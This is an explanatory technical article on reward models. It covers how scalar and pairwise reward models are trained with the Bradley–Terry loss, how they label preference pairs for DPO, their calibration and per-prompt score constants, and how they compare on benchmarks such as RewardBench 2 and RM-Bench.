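# Scalar reward models and their use as labellers of preference data

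## Reward models, preference pairs and automatic labelling

A reward model is a neural network that scores the output of another model. It usually takes a prompt and one response and returns a single number, which should be higher for responses that people would like better. Developers of language models use reward models for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a summary is faithful. They collect human judgements on a limited number of responses, train the reward model to predict those judgements, and then use its predictions in place of human judgements on many more responses. This practice developed as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although much of it no longer involves reinforcement learning.

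### One prompt, from two answers to a score

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes training a language model, called the *policy*, to summarise posts from the forum Reddit in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). The policy picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can give many different responses. In the post used to illustrate the task, a 20-year-old man writes that he is going to the beach the next day on his first ever date and would like some tips. Suppose one summary mentions a date with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring. Another says that this is his first date, that they are cycling there and that he is nervous. A human annotator reads the post and both summaries and picks the second.

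A *preference pair* is a prompt with two responses, one marked *chosen* and the other *rejected*. The pair does not record why one response was chosen or how close the choice was.

To turn such pairs into a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues took a language model already trained to write summaries and added a layer that outputs one number. The network scores the two summaries separately, and training adjusts it until the one the annotator chose tends to score higher. This method assumes, as the Bradley–Terry model of 1952 does, that the gap between the scores determines the odds that an annotator would pick one over the other. Their dataset had 64,832 comparisons. Once trained, the network can score a summary even if no annotator has read it or the original post.

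Using a reward model saves human work. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had annotators rank responses to about 33,000 prompts. The researchers then trained the policy on 31,000 prompts without human labels, using the reward model for feedback.

### Why annotators compare instead of giving marks

People do not hold to a scale when they give marks out of ten, though marks look simpler than comparisons and would give the reward model a number to copy. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed annotators pairs of short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and found it much easier to get consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They also tested whether comparisons make a better training target than perfect marks, using the true rewards in place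 of human opinion. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

*SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, points out that forced choices are noisy when the two candidates are about equally good, while marks are noisy at the boundary between one grade and the next. Christiano and colleagues let annotators declare a tie and discarded pairs that the annotators could not compare. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues asked how strong each preference was and dropped the weakest.

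Ranking also speeds up labelling. Ouyang and colleagues showed each annotator between four and nine responses to rank, and a ranking of nine contains 36 comparisons. Judging is also easier than writing. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it.

People disagree about many pairs. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time, as did the researchers on the summarisation project, where coin flips would give 50%. In Bai and colleagues' work at Anthropic, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of pairs. A reward model that disagrees with an annotator on a quarter of pairs may therefore be doing about as well as a second annotator would, and we can't tell from the overall agreement rate alone which disagreements are mistakes and which are differences of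 taste.

### Two uses for the same score

In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that score higher. Developers usually add a penalty if the policy drifts too far from the starting model, since the reward model is only reliable on text similar to its training data.

A reward model can also be used as a *labeller*. Developers sample several responses to each prompt, score them all, and record a high-scoring one as chosen and a low-scoring one as rejected. This produces a dataset of preference pairs like the annotators', except that the choices come from the reward model's scores. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) describes using a single reward model's scores as rewards in one training set-up and to select preference pairs in the other.

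A reward model's errors have different effects in reinforcement learning and in labelling. In reinforcement learning, the size of each score affects the update, and the developers can discard the score afterwards. Labelling reduces the scores to "chosen" or "rejected", so a small difference between two responses looks the same as a large one unless someone keeps the scores. Other developers can also download the dataset years later and train on its labels without ever running the model that produced them.

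Pairwise reward models and general-purpose language models can also label preference data. Pairwise reward models read two responses together and pick one. General-purpose language models are instructed to score responses, such as the 120-billion-parameter open model that scored them for the Japanese models in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026).

### What DPO does with a pair

Most of these datasets feed direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a policy can learn from preference pairs directly, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning loop. For each pair, training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. It measures both against a frozen copy of the model from before training, the reference model. The loss for one pair, which training tries to make small,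 is

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{p(y_w)}{q(y_w)} - \log \frac{p(y_l)}{q(y_l)}\right]\right)
$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The term $p$ is the probability that the policy assigns to a response given the prompt, and $q$ is the probability assigned by the frozen copy, which serves as the reference model. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how close training keeps the policy to the reference model. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.1 for a small chat model at the Chinese video platform Bilibili.

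At the start of training, the policy and the frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63. The loss depends only on the gap between the two terms, so it can fall even while the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the probability of the rejected one drops faster.

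Rafailov and colleagues also showed that a pair has a stronger effect on the policy the more the policy currently favours the rejected response, relative to the frozen copy. This is sensible if the label is right, because training then concentrates on pairs the policy has in the wrong order. But if the label is wrong, the pair has the strongest effect when the policy had the order right. The loss has no term for where the label came from or how sure anyone was of it.

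### Why models took over the labelling

The obvious reason to automate labelling is that human comparisons take a lot of time and money. Stiennon and colleagues' training set took thousands of hours of annotators' time and a lot of the researchers' own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that a human comparison costs roughly two to five dollars, and a language model's judgement about a tenth of that. At that rate, 100,000 human comparisons cost between $200,000 and $500,000. Lambert puts a typical contract with a data vendor at about $500,000 and says much of the first batches is discarded.

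Labelling speed matters because the policy keeps changing. Human preferences about last month's responses contain little information about the mistakes the policy makes now. Christiano and colleagues saw an extreme case when they trained a reward model only on comparisons from the start of training. In the game Pong, the resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless rallies. To address this problem, Bai and colleagues retrained their reward model and policy roughly every week on fresh human comparisons. They collected 22,000 comparisons this way in about five weeks.

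DPO has the same problem. In principle its pairs should be *on-policy data*, meaning responses sampled from the policy that trains on them, but as Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge, developers would like to reuse public datasets, whose responses often come from other models. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, argued that this mismatch limits DPO's performance. Ideally the pairs would come from the policy that training is trying to reach, but people cannot label the output of a model that does not exist yet. So they trained a pairwise reward model on the existing human comparisons, sampled new responses from their starting model, kept a selection that favoured high scores, and had the reward model label the pairs.

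Their reward model agreed with the human label on only 73% of held-out summary pairs and 70% of held-out dialogue pairs. Policies trained on its labels still beat policies trained directly on the human labels, in evaluations that included human raters. This is probably the best early argument for automatic labelling, because it suggests that mediocre labels can be more useful than human ones if the responses being labelled are better chosen.

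Li and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained their model to refuse unsafe requests. They first used human-written refusals as the chosen responses. The model assigned these very low probability, and training it toward them made it refuse too often and lose other skills. These side effects disappeared when the researchers switched to refusals the model had written itself under a special instruction.

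Some developers now label preference pairs during training. For *Ministral 3* (2026), a family of small models from the French company Mistral, the policy generated two responses to each training prompt and a pairwise reward model ranked them. The developers found this significantly better than DPO on a fixed dataset, particularly for preventing responses that never end. Human annotators could hardly label responses this quickly. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also finds that repeated rounds of DPO beat a single round on fixed data, but notes that the repeated sampling and labelling require a lot of computation.

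People still help label preference data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), for example, describes a pipeline in which human-verified labels guide a language model that does most of the annotation. But people often read only a small share of the pairs, and in some datasets they read none.

### From backflips to chatbots

The method began outside language in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect. By 2020 Stiennon and colleagues had applied it to summaries, where a model trained on human feedback beat a conventionally trained one ten times its size. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train a general assistant, InstructGPT, and Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used it to train theirs. At the end of that year *Constitutional AI* replaced the human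 choices about harmlessness with choices by a language model working from written principles.

DPO, introduced in May 2023, created a demand for ready-made preference pairs. UltraFeedback, a public dataset, met much of this demand. It has 64,000 prompts with four responses each, all scored by OpenAI's model GPT-4. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) recounts that the developers of the chat model Zephyr turned these scores into pairs by taking the top response as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. These pairs used no human preference labels. *Zephyr* (2023) reports that the 7-billion-parameter model trained on them outscored Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on a standard test of conversation.

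### When the labeller is wrong

Bai and colleagues published an example in which their reward models scored a false answer far higher than an honest one. The prompt asks how US presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant admits to not knowing and suggests a web search. The other response is fluent and detailed but wrongly puts the total number of electors at 270, which is roughly the number needed to win. Bai and colleagues wrote the false response themselves and suspect it was unlike anything in the reward models' training data, so such failures may be rarer on ordinary samples. But a labeller that made this mistake would mark the false answer as chosen, and DPO would then train the policy towards it.

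Other errors are milder and more regular. When annotators improved a summary by making it shorter, a second group of people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, while Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. A reward model that favours longer responses brings that bias to every pair it labels, whereas a tired annotator who misjudges a pair spoils only one label. The policy trained on the reward model's labels may then write the responses for the next dataset. The effect of labelling errors therefore depends on whether they are random or systematic, and on how much of them survives each round of training.

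## How a scalar reward model scores a single response

### From text to one number

A scalar reward model usually begins as an ordinary language model. A language model splits text into tokens, passes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token through a stack of layers, and uses an output layer to turn the last vector into a probability for every possible next token. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual conversion, which replaces the output layer with a much smaller one that produces a single number.

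To score a response, a program joins the prompt and the response into one text and runs it through the layers. It keeps the vector that the last layer produces for the final token, known as the final hidden state. In these models a token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the final vector is the only one that can reflect the whole response. The new layer multiplies each entry of this vector by a learned weight and adds up the products:

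$$
r(x, y) = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots + w_d h_d
$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $h_1$ to $h_d$ the entries of the hidden state and $w_1$ to $w_d$ the weights. $d$ is often several thousand, but suppose it were three, with weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6. If the better of the two summaries of the post about a first date has the hidden state (0.5, −1, 2), its score is 0.2 − 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.2. If the other has (0.5, −0.5, 0.5), its score is 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4.

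The model generates no text before it produces the score, so there is no written reasoning to inspect. The new layer only takes a weighted sum, so it can't detect anything that the layers below have missed. Accurate answers can score higher than inaccurate ones only if accuracy already affects the hidden state. The choice of starting model therefore matters a good deal. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged mathematics better than those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The Qwen models are themselves strong at mathematics.

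### What training does with a pair

Training needs a rule that connects scores to annotators' choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ is

$$
P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}
$$

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Ernst Zermelo in 1929, before Bradley and Terry formalised it. Chess ratings use the same formula on a different scale, where a gap of 0.8 equals about 140 rating points.

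The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. With $r_w$ for the score of the chosen response and $r_l$ for that of the rejected one,

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial (r_w - r_l)} = \sigma(r_w - r_l) - 1
$$

DPO applies the same function to a different gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) calls this whole step logistic regression on reward differences, which is a fair description.

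For the two summaries, the gap is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. The model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.69, the loss is 0.37, and the gradient with respect to the gap is −0.31. The gradient is negative, so widening the gap would lower the loss, and its magnitude, 0.31, measures how strongly training on this pair acts to widen the gap. Other gaps give the following values.

| Gap (chosen minus rejected) | Probability of the annotator's choice | Loss | Size of gradient |
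| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

As in DPO, the pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels influence training the most, even when the label is wrong, while pairs it already ranks as labelled by a wide margin have almost no influence.

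The gradient reaches the weights through the difference between the two hidden states, which in the example is (0, −0.5, 1.5). One training step of size 0.1 changes the second weight from 0.2 to about 0.18 and the third from 0.6 to about 0.65. The gap grows from 0.80 to 0.88. The score of the rejected summary also rises, from 0.40 to 0.43, and nothing in the loss objects to that. The first weight stays exactly where it was, because the two summaries have the same first entry. (In real training the layers below change too.)

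The loss is also why a gap can be read as a probability. Suppose 73 out of 100 annotators prefer one response to another, and the training data includes all their votes. The average gradient is then $\sigma(\text{gap}) - 0.73$. It is zero when the model's probability is 0.73, at a gap of about 1. If the gap grows beyond that, training on the other 27 votes narrows it again. But most datasets have only one vote per pair. A network large enough to memorise those votes can keep lowering the loss by widening every gap, which makes its probabilities too confident.

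### Pairs in training, single responses in scoring

A scalar reward model scores each response on its own. *Robometer* (2026), a paper on reward models for robot videos, points out that even in training the network scores the two responses separately, and only the loss combines their scores. The loss is not used after training, so the model can score a single response.

A scalar model scores each response separately, so scoring many candidates takes relatively little compute. Sixteen responses to a prompt take sixteen runs of the network, while comparing every pair would take 120. A response's score also doesn't depend on what else is in the batch. The drawback is that the model can't directly compare two nearly identical answers to find where they differ, as a pairwise reward model can.

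### What the comparisons leave undetermined

Let $c(x)$ be any number that depends on the prompt alone, and add it to the score of every response to that prompt. The gap between two responses becomes

$$
\big(r(x, y_1) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x, y_2) + c(x)\big) = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)
$$

The constant cancels, so all probabilities, losses and gradients with respect to a gap stay the same. Zhao proves this and concludes that the zero level of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt. In the toy example, raising the first weight from 0.4 to 4.4 adds 2 to both summaries' scores, making them 3.2 and 2.4. The probability is still 0.69, so no comparison between these two summaries can distinguish the two versions of the model.

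Chess ratings also have a free constant, but only one for the whole pool of players, because games connect every player to every other, directly or through a chain of opponents. Fang and colleagues describe this connectedness as a necessary condition for one global ranking. Annotators of preference data normally compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt is a separate pool with its own free constant.

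A trained network uses the same weights for every prompt, so similar prompts probably get similar constants. The starting model also influences the constants. But if some of them were bad, the training loss would be no higher.

### Three tempting readings

On a prompt whose constant is high, a score of 5 could belong to the best of several bad answers or to the worst of several good ones. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that, for image generators, a Bradley–Terry score often fails to measure how good an image is, even when the model predicts human preferences accurately. It replaces the raw score with an expected win rate, the average probability that a sample beats other samples. If three responses score 5, 4.2 and 3, the first beats the others with probabilities of 0.69 and 0.88, for a win rate of about 0.79. Adding 10 to all three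 scores does not change the win rates. The win rate still depends on the other responses, so a mediocre response among terrible ones would get a high value.

Comparing scores across prompts is even riskier because the error is easy to miss. An answer that scores 3 on one prompt need not be better than an answer that scores 2 on another, since each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant, and the two constants may differ by more than 1. Developers make this comparison whenever they filter a dataset by a single threshold. If they keep every response that scores above 2, they keep more from prompts with high constants, even if those responses are no better.

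Preference datasets compare responses to the same prompt by convention. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't require the two responses to share a prompt. It also argues that comparisons across prompts could be easier to label correctly, because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality than responses to the same one, at least if quality within a prompt follows a bell curve or something like it. It is unclear whether people can sensibly compare responses as different as a recipe and a proof.

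*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests such comparisons in image generation, using pairs with one image and two descriptions, only one of them correct. The prompt differs within each pair, so the constants don't cancel. HPSv3, a widely used model that its developers trained on ordinary preference pairs, averaged 76.5% on these tests. The vision-language model it started from averaged 89.4% when asked whether the picture was a good image of the description. Su and colleagues conclude that preference training erodes the ability to understand images. The free constants may also account for some of the drop, because ordinary pairs don't constrain how the scores of two prompts compare. When Su and colleagues added same-image pairs to the training data, the model improved at this task and still predicted human preferences at least as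 well as existing reward models.

The third reading, that a gap of 2 means the same thing on every prompt, is the most defensible. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, a gap of 2 always corresponds to an 88% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred. But the gap does not measure how much better that response is. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without a typing error to the same answer with one, so the gap could be large even though the difference hardly matters.

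*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming that an annotator perceives the true difference in quality plus random noise with a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavy tails). The gap between two scores therefore measures the difference in quality in units of annotator noise. For example, if a true difference of 2 produces 88% agreement on an easy prompt, the same difference produces 73% agreement on a difficult prompt where the noise is twice as large. A well-trained model's scores would differ by only 1 on the difficult prompt.

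The range of scores also varies between prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) used a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons to score 100 responses to each of ten prompts. The curve of score against rank differed from prompt to prompt, so a score gap of 2 might span a large share of the responses on one prompt and only a few on another. This variation may be accurate, since answers to some prompts differ more in quality than answers to others. But a fixed minimum gap will discard most pairs on some prompts and few on others.

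### When a gap can be read as a probability

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. Among pairs where it gives the first response a 70% chance of winning, the first response should win 70% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers group predictions into bins by probability, take the absolute difference between the average prediction and the actual frequency in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the data. If a bin has an average prediction of 0.9 but the favoured response wins only 75% of the time, the bin adds 0.15 times its share of the data to the error.

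Calibration is separate from accuracy. Doubling every score keeps the responses in the same order, so the model's accuracy doesn't change. But a gap of 1 between two scores becomes a gap of 2, which raises the predicted probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred from 0.73 to 0.88, so at most one of the two versions can be calibrated.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured how far the two go together in practice. They took the Bradley–Terry models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a test in which each prompt usually has one correct response and three incorrect ones. They converted the four scores into four probabilities with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options: each response gets the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of all four exponentials. (The paper's appendix prints the ratio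 without exponentials, which makes sense only if the scores have already been exponentiated.)

Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. This link was strong overall but weakest for mathematics and for prompts with exact instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that in these areas a small slip makes the whole answer wrong, so confidence is a poor guide to correctness. They left out two models trained by quantile regression because their outputs are not scores in the Bradley–Terry sense. One of these, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, was among the better models on the leaderboard, so a model can rank responses well even if the differences between its outputs can't be interpreted as probabilities.

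Reward models learn to predict the choices of annotators, who disagree with each other, whereas a benchmark has answers that its makers have checked. A model that correctly predicts that 75% of annotators will choose the right answer would therefore look underconfident on a benchmark that always counts that answer as correct. For a labeller, it matters whether the developers want the probability that annotators prefer a response or the probability that the response is correct.

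Errors can also cancel out in an average. Suppose a model gives its preferred response a 70% probability of being better in many pairs, half about everyday advice and half about mathematics. If it is right on 85% of the advice pairs and 55% of the mathematics pairs, its predictions are perfectly calibrated overall. Thies and colleagues make the same point with weather forecasts, where the predicted chance of rain can be wrong in each of two seasons but right on average over both. Developers who want to rely on a labeller's score gaps for mathematics therefore have to check them on mathematics pairs alone.

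If the gaps are too wide or too narrow, they can be corrected with Platt scaling, which multiplies each gap by a number $a$, adds a number $b$ and applies $\sigma$ to the result. *WildReward* (2026) fits the two numbers on half of a test set and checks them on the other half. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, a gap of 2 would mean a probability of 73%, where the plain formula gives 88%. For labelling, $b$ should be zero, because swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the gap, and the two probabilities add up to one only if there is no offset. The paper also finds that accuracy rises with the minimum gap, so even without an exact probability, a wide gap is better evidence than a narrow one.

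Another option is to collect information about how strong each preference is, as well as which response was chosen. *ResponseRank* (2025) trains reward models with this information. The version that infers strength from agreement scored 3.0 percentage points higher on RewardBench 2 than plain Bradley–Terry training, and it needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the plain method's final result.

The gap between two responses' scores can be read as a probability if the developers trained the model with the Bradley–Terry loss or rescaled its gaps afterwards, and then checked the result on held-out comparisons similar to the ones they want to label. This is the probability that the annotators behind the training data would prefer one response over the other, and other people may not share their preferences.

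### Models trained on marks

The free constant disappears if the training data contain ratings of individual responses, because the ratings fix the scale. In HelpSteer2, a public dataset, human annotators rate each response on several attributes, including helpfulness, correctness, coherence and verbosity. In the standard way to train on such data, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, the new layer outputs one number per attribute, and the loss is the sum of the squared differences between these numbers and the annotators' ratings. If an annotator gave a response 3 for helpfulness and the model outputs 3, the loss for that attribute is zero. Adding 2 to that output raises the loss to 4.

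An anchored score lets a developer make decisions that comparisons alone don't support, such as dropping a prompt because all its responses are poor or applying one threshold to a whole dataset. But these decisions are only as reliable as the marks. If one group of annotators marks strictly and is assigned the legal questions, the marks contain a prompt-dependent constant of their own, and the model will learn it. The gap between two predicted marks also no longer gives a probability of preference directly, though scaling can convert it into one. WildReward is trained with ordinal regression, which treats marks as ordered grades and doesn't assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4.

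Ratings of single responses are also scarcer than choices between two responses. Zhang and colleagues consider ratings by language models low in quality and ratings by people hard to collect in bulk. They found that models trained on ratings often rank responses less well than models trained on pairs. In one experiment, they trained one model of each kind and averaged their outputs. The average was worse at picking the best of several responses than the pair-trained model alone.

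Zhang and colleagues got better results from one network with two output layers, one trained on 80,000 preference pairs and the other on marks from HelpSteer2. Both layers use the same hidden state, so training each one improves the representation that the other uses. The layer trained on pairs alone performed about as well as the average of both layers, which suggests that much of the benefit of the marks had passed into the shared layers. They also prove that a high score from the pair-trained layer guarantees a minimum average mark, but the guarantee includes an error term that could be large, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

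According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model) predicts 19 interpretable values for each response and led the original RewardBench leaderboard when it came out. A person who doubts one of its labels can check which of the 19 values was responsible.

To rank responses, though, someone has to combine the values into one number, and the choice of weights can change which response wins. If one answer gets 4 for helpfulness, 4 for coherence and 1 for correctness, and another gets 3 for each, their plain averages are equal. If correctness counts double, the first answer's average falls to 2.5 and the second wins. A model trained on pairs makes similar trade-offs, but nobody chose them and they are hard to read from the model's parameters.

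### How current models perform

Most reward model benchmarks test whether the model gives the correct response the highest score. RewardBench 2 does this for 1,865 prompts in six areas, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time in five of them. Some of its prompts include instructions such as avoiding the letter "u", and some of its answers contain subtle factual errors. Leading models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, for example, has a reported score of 95.0 on the original and 76.5 on RewardBench 2.

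The sixth area, Ties, is unusual because it also takes into account the size of the gaps between scores. Its questions, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow", have several equally good answers. A model does well if every correct answer scores above every incorrect one, and if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A model that scores "red" at 3, "green" at 2.6 and "brown" at 1 would pass. If "green" scored 1.2, the order would still be right, but the model would fail the second condition, because "red" would be 1.8 above "green" and "green" only 0.2 above "brown".

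RM-Bench, another common test, uses pairs of answers and reports results at three levels of difficulty. In the hard pairs, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, so a model that favours length and formatting will score below chance (50%). The table combines RewardBench 2 results from Malik and colleagues with RM-Bench results from *Patterning in Practice* (2026), except for INF-ORM's RM-Bench average, which comes from *Skill-RM* (2026).

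| Scalar reward model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench, average | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | – | 69.2 | 55.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5 | 75.4 | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 75.3 | 67.6 | 42.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 | 81.1 | 67.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 82.6 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 92.8 | 86.5 |
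| The same, 40-million-pair version | – | 96.0 | 93.5 |

The two tests can give conflicting results. Skywork's older 27-billion-parameter model scores respectably on RewardBench 2 but below chance on the hard pairs of RM-Bench. The training data are a likely cause. *Patterning in Practice* trained a smaller model from the same Gemma 2 family on Skywork's public preference dataset, and it scored almost the same on the hard pairs, 42.4.

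A reward model's size seems to matter less than its training data. In the newer Skywork series, even the 0.6-billion-parameter model averages 74.4 on RM-Bench, ahead of a 70-billion-parameter reward model from the Nemotron family at 72.2. On RewardBench 2, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports 53.2 for its best training method on Qwen3-8B, while Skywork's 8B model, also from the Qwen3 family, scores 78.4. The two projects differ in more than their data, but their architectures are nearly the same, so architecture probably doesn't explain the 25-point gap.

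Scalar models compare well with reward models that write out their reasoning before judging. In *Skill-RM*'s comparison from June 2026, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2, while two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models scored 71.0 and 70.1. On JudgeBench, another test, a reasoning model scored slightly higher, at 82.0 against 80.0. Malik and colleagues also tested general-purpose models as judges, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 79.5. That model dates from 2025, so its score doesn't show how well current general-purpose models can judge.

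Scores on RewardBench 2 can still improve. Even the 84.1 average includes only 66.3 for precise instructions, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page, which has results for 188 models, lists the test as not saturated. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (November 2026) tests models on long research reports. It counts a scalar model as correct only if the model gives the best report the highest score, and a stricter version requires the model to rank all the reports correctly.

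A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts how well it picks the best of several responses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to prompts from seven other benchmarks, and the quality of their picks had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. A labeller does something similar when it selects the chosen response, although the experiment didn't test whether the lowest-scored response was really the worst.

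The benchmark predicted results much less well for reinforcement learning. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and some of the highest-scoring ones did badly because they were trained from a different starting model than the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a leading reward model to their own starting model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

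## How pairwise reward models differ

A pairwise reward model reads a prompt and two responses together and returns the probability that the first response is better. A scalar reward model gets the same kind of probability from two separate scores. The two models compute

$$
\text{scalar: } \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{pairwise: } \sigma\big(f(x, y_1, y_2)\big)
$$

The function $f$ takes both responses at once and need not separate into one term per response. A pairwise model therefore has no arbitrary constant for each prompt, but it also cannot score a single response on its own.

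### Input and output are separate choices

Reward models differ in how many responses they read and in whether they write out reasoning before they decide. Discussions often merge these two choices by contrasting a model that outputs only a number with one that compares two answers and explains its verdict. All four combinations exist. Skywork's scalar models read one response and output a number, while PairRanker, described below, reads two responses and outputs a number. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges, which are language models that write out their reasoning. One version reads two responses and names the better one, and another reads a single response and scores it from 0 to 10.

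"Pairwise" can also describe the training loss, and in that sense the Bradley–Terry loss of a scalar model is pairwise too. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) addresses only the choice of training loss, and it describes the earlier evidence as inconsistent. Training on pairs beat training on numerical targets for mathematical reasoning and for ranking speech quality, but not reliably in Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments. These results don't show whether a model should see both responses when it judges.

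### PairRanker

In *LLM-BLENDER*, Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) wanted to pick the best of eleven open models' answers to each instruction. Because many answers were close in quality, they built PairRanker, a 400-million-parameter model that compares two candidates directly.

PairRanker takes the prompt and both responses as one text, with a marker token in front of each part. The network produces a vector for each marker. The prompt's vector is joined to the first response's vector and passed through five small layers, which output a score for the first response. The second response is scored the same way. If the scores are 1.1 and 0.4, the model's confidence in the first response is the difference, 0.7. Each response gets a single score, as it would from a scalar reward model, but that score can change when the response is paired with a different one.

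Jiang and colleagues labelled the training pairs with an automatic measure, BARTScore, rather than human judgements. The response that scored as closer to a reference answer counted as better. Each prompt had eleven candidate responses, which make 55 pairs, but five pairs per prompt were enough for decent results. Training took two days on a single graphics card.

PairRM, a reward model of this design, has also labelled preference data for training a far larger policy. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites a chat model trained on PairRM's labels that reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.4% on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, compared with 17.1% for Mistral's own 7-billion-parameter chat model. This rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference model's, adjusted for length.

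### Reading the verdict from two tokens

Dong and colleagues used a different design, which needs no new output layer. They wrote each training pair as a text containing the conversation, a response labelled A and a response labelled B, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to continue the text with the letter of the better response. To judge a new pair, a program reads off the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens A and B and computes

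$$
P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}
$$

If the model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.2, the first response wins with a probability of 0.75, because the remaining 0.2 on other tokens is ignored. The model writes no reasoning, so a judgement takes a single pass through the network. Liu and colleagues' 2023 labeller already worked in much the same way.

### What direct comparison can catch

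Scalar and pairwise reward models both use attention, which updates one token's vector using the vectors of other tokens. In a scalar model, attention can draw only on the prompt and the response being scored, while in a pairwise model it can also draw on the other response.

Suppose two solutions to an equation differ only in line seven, where one has +3 and the other has −3. A scalar model has to detect the wrong sign while reading that solution alone, then lower the score by more than its random variation between similar texts. A pairwise model can compare the two seventh lines directly, so it doesn't have to search for where the solutions differ, though it still has to work out which sign is right.

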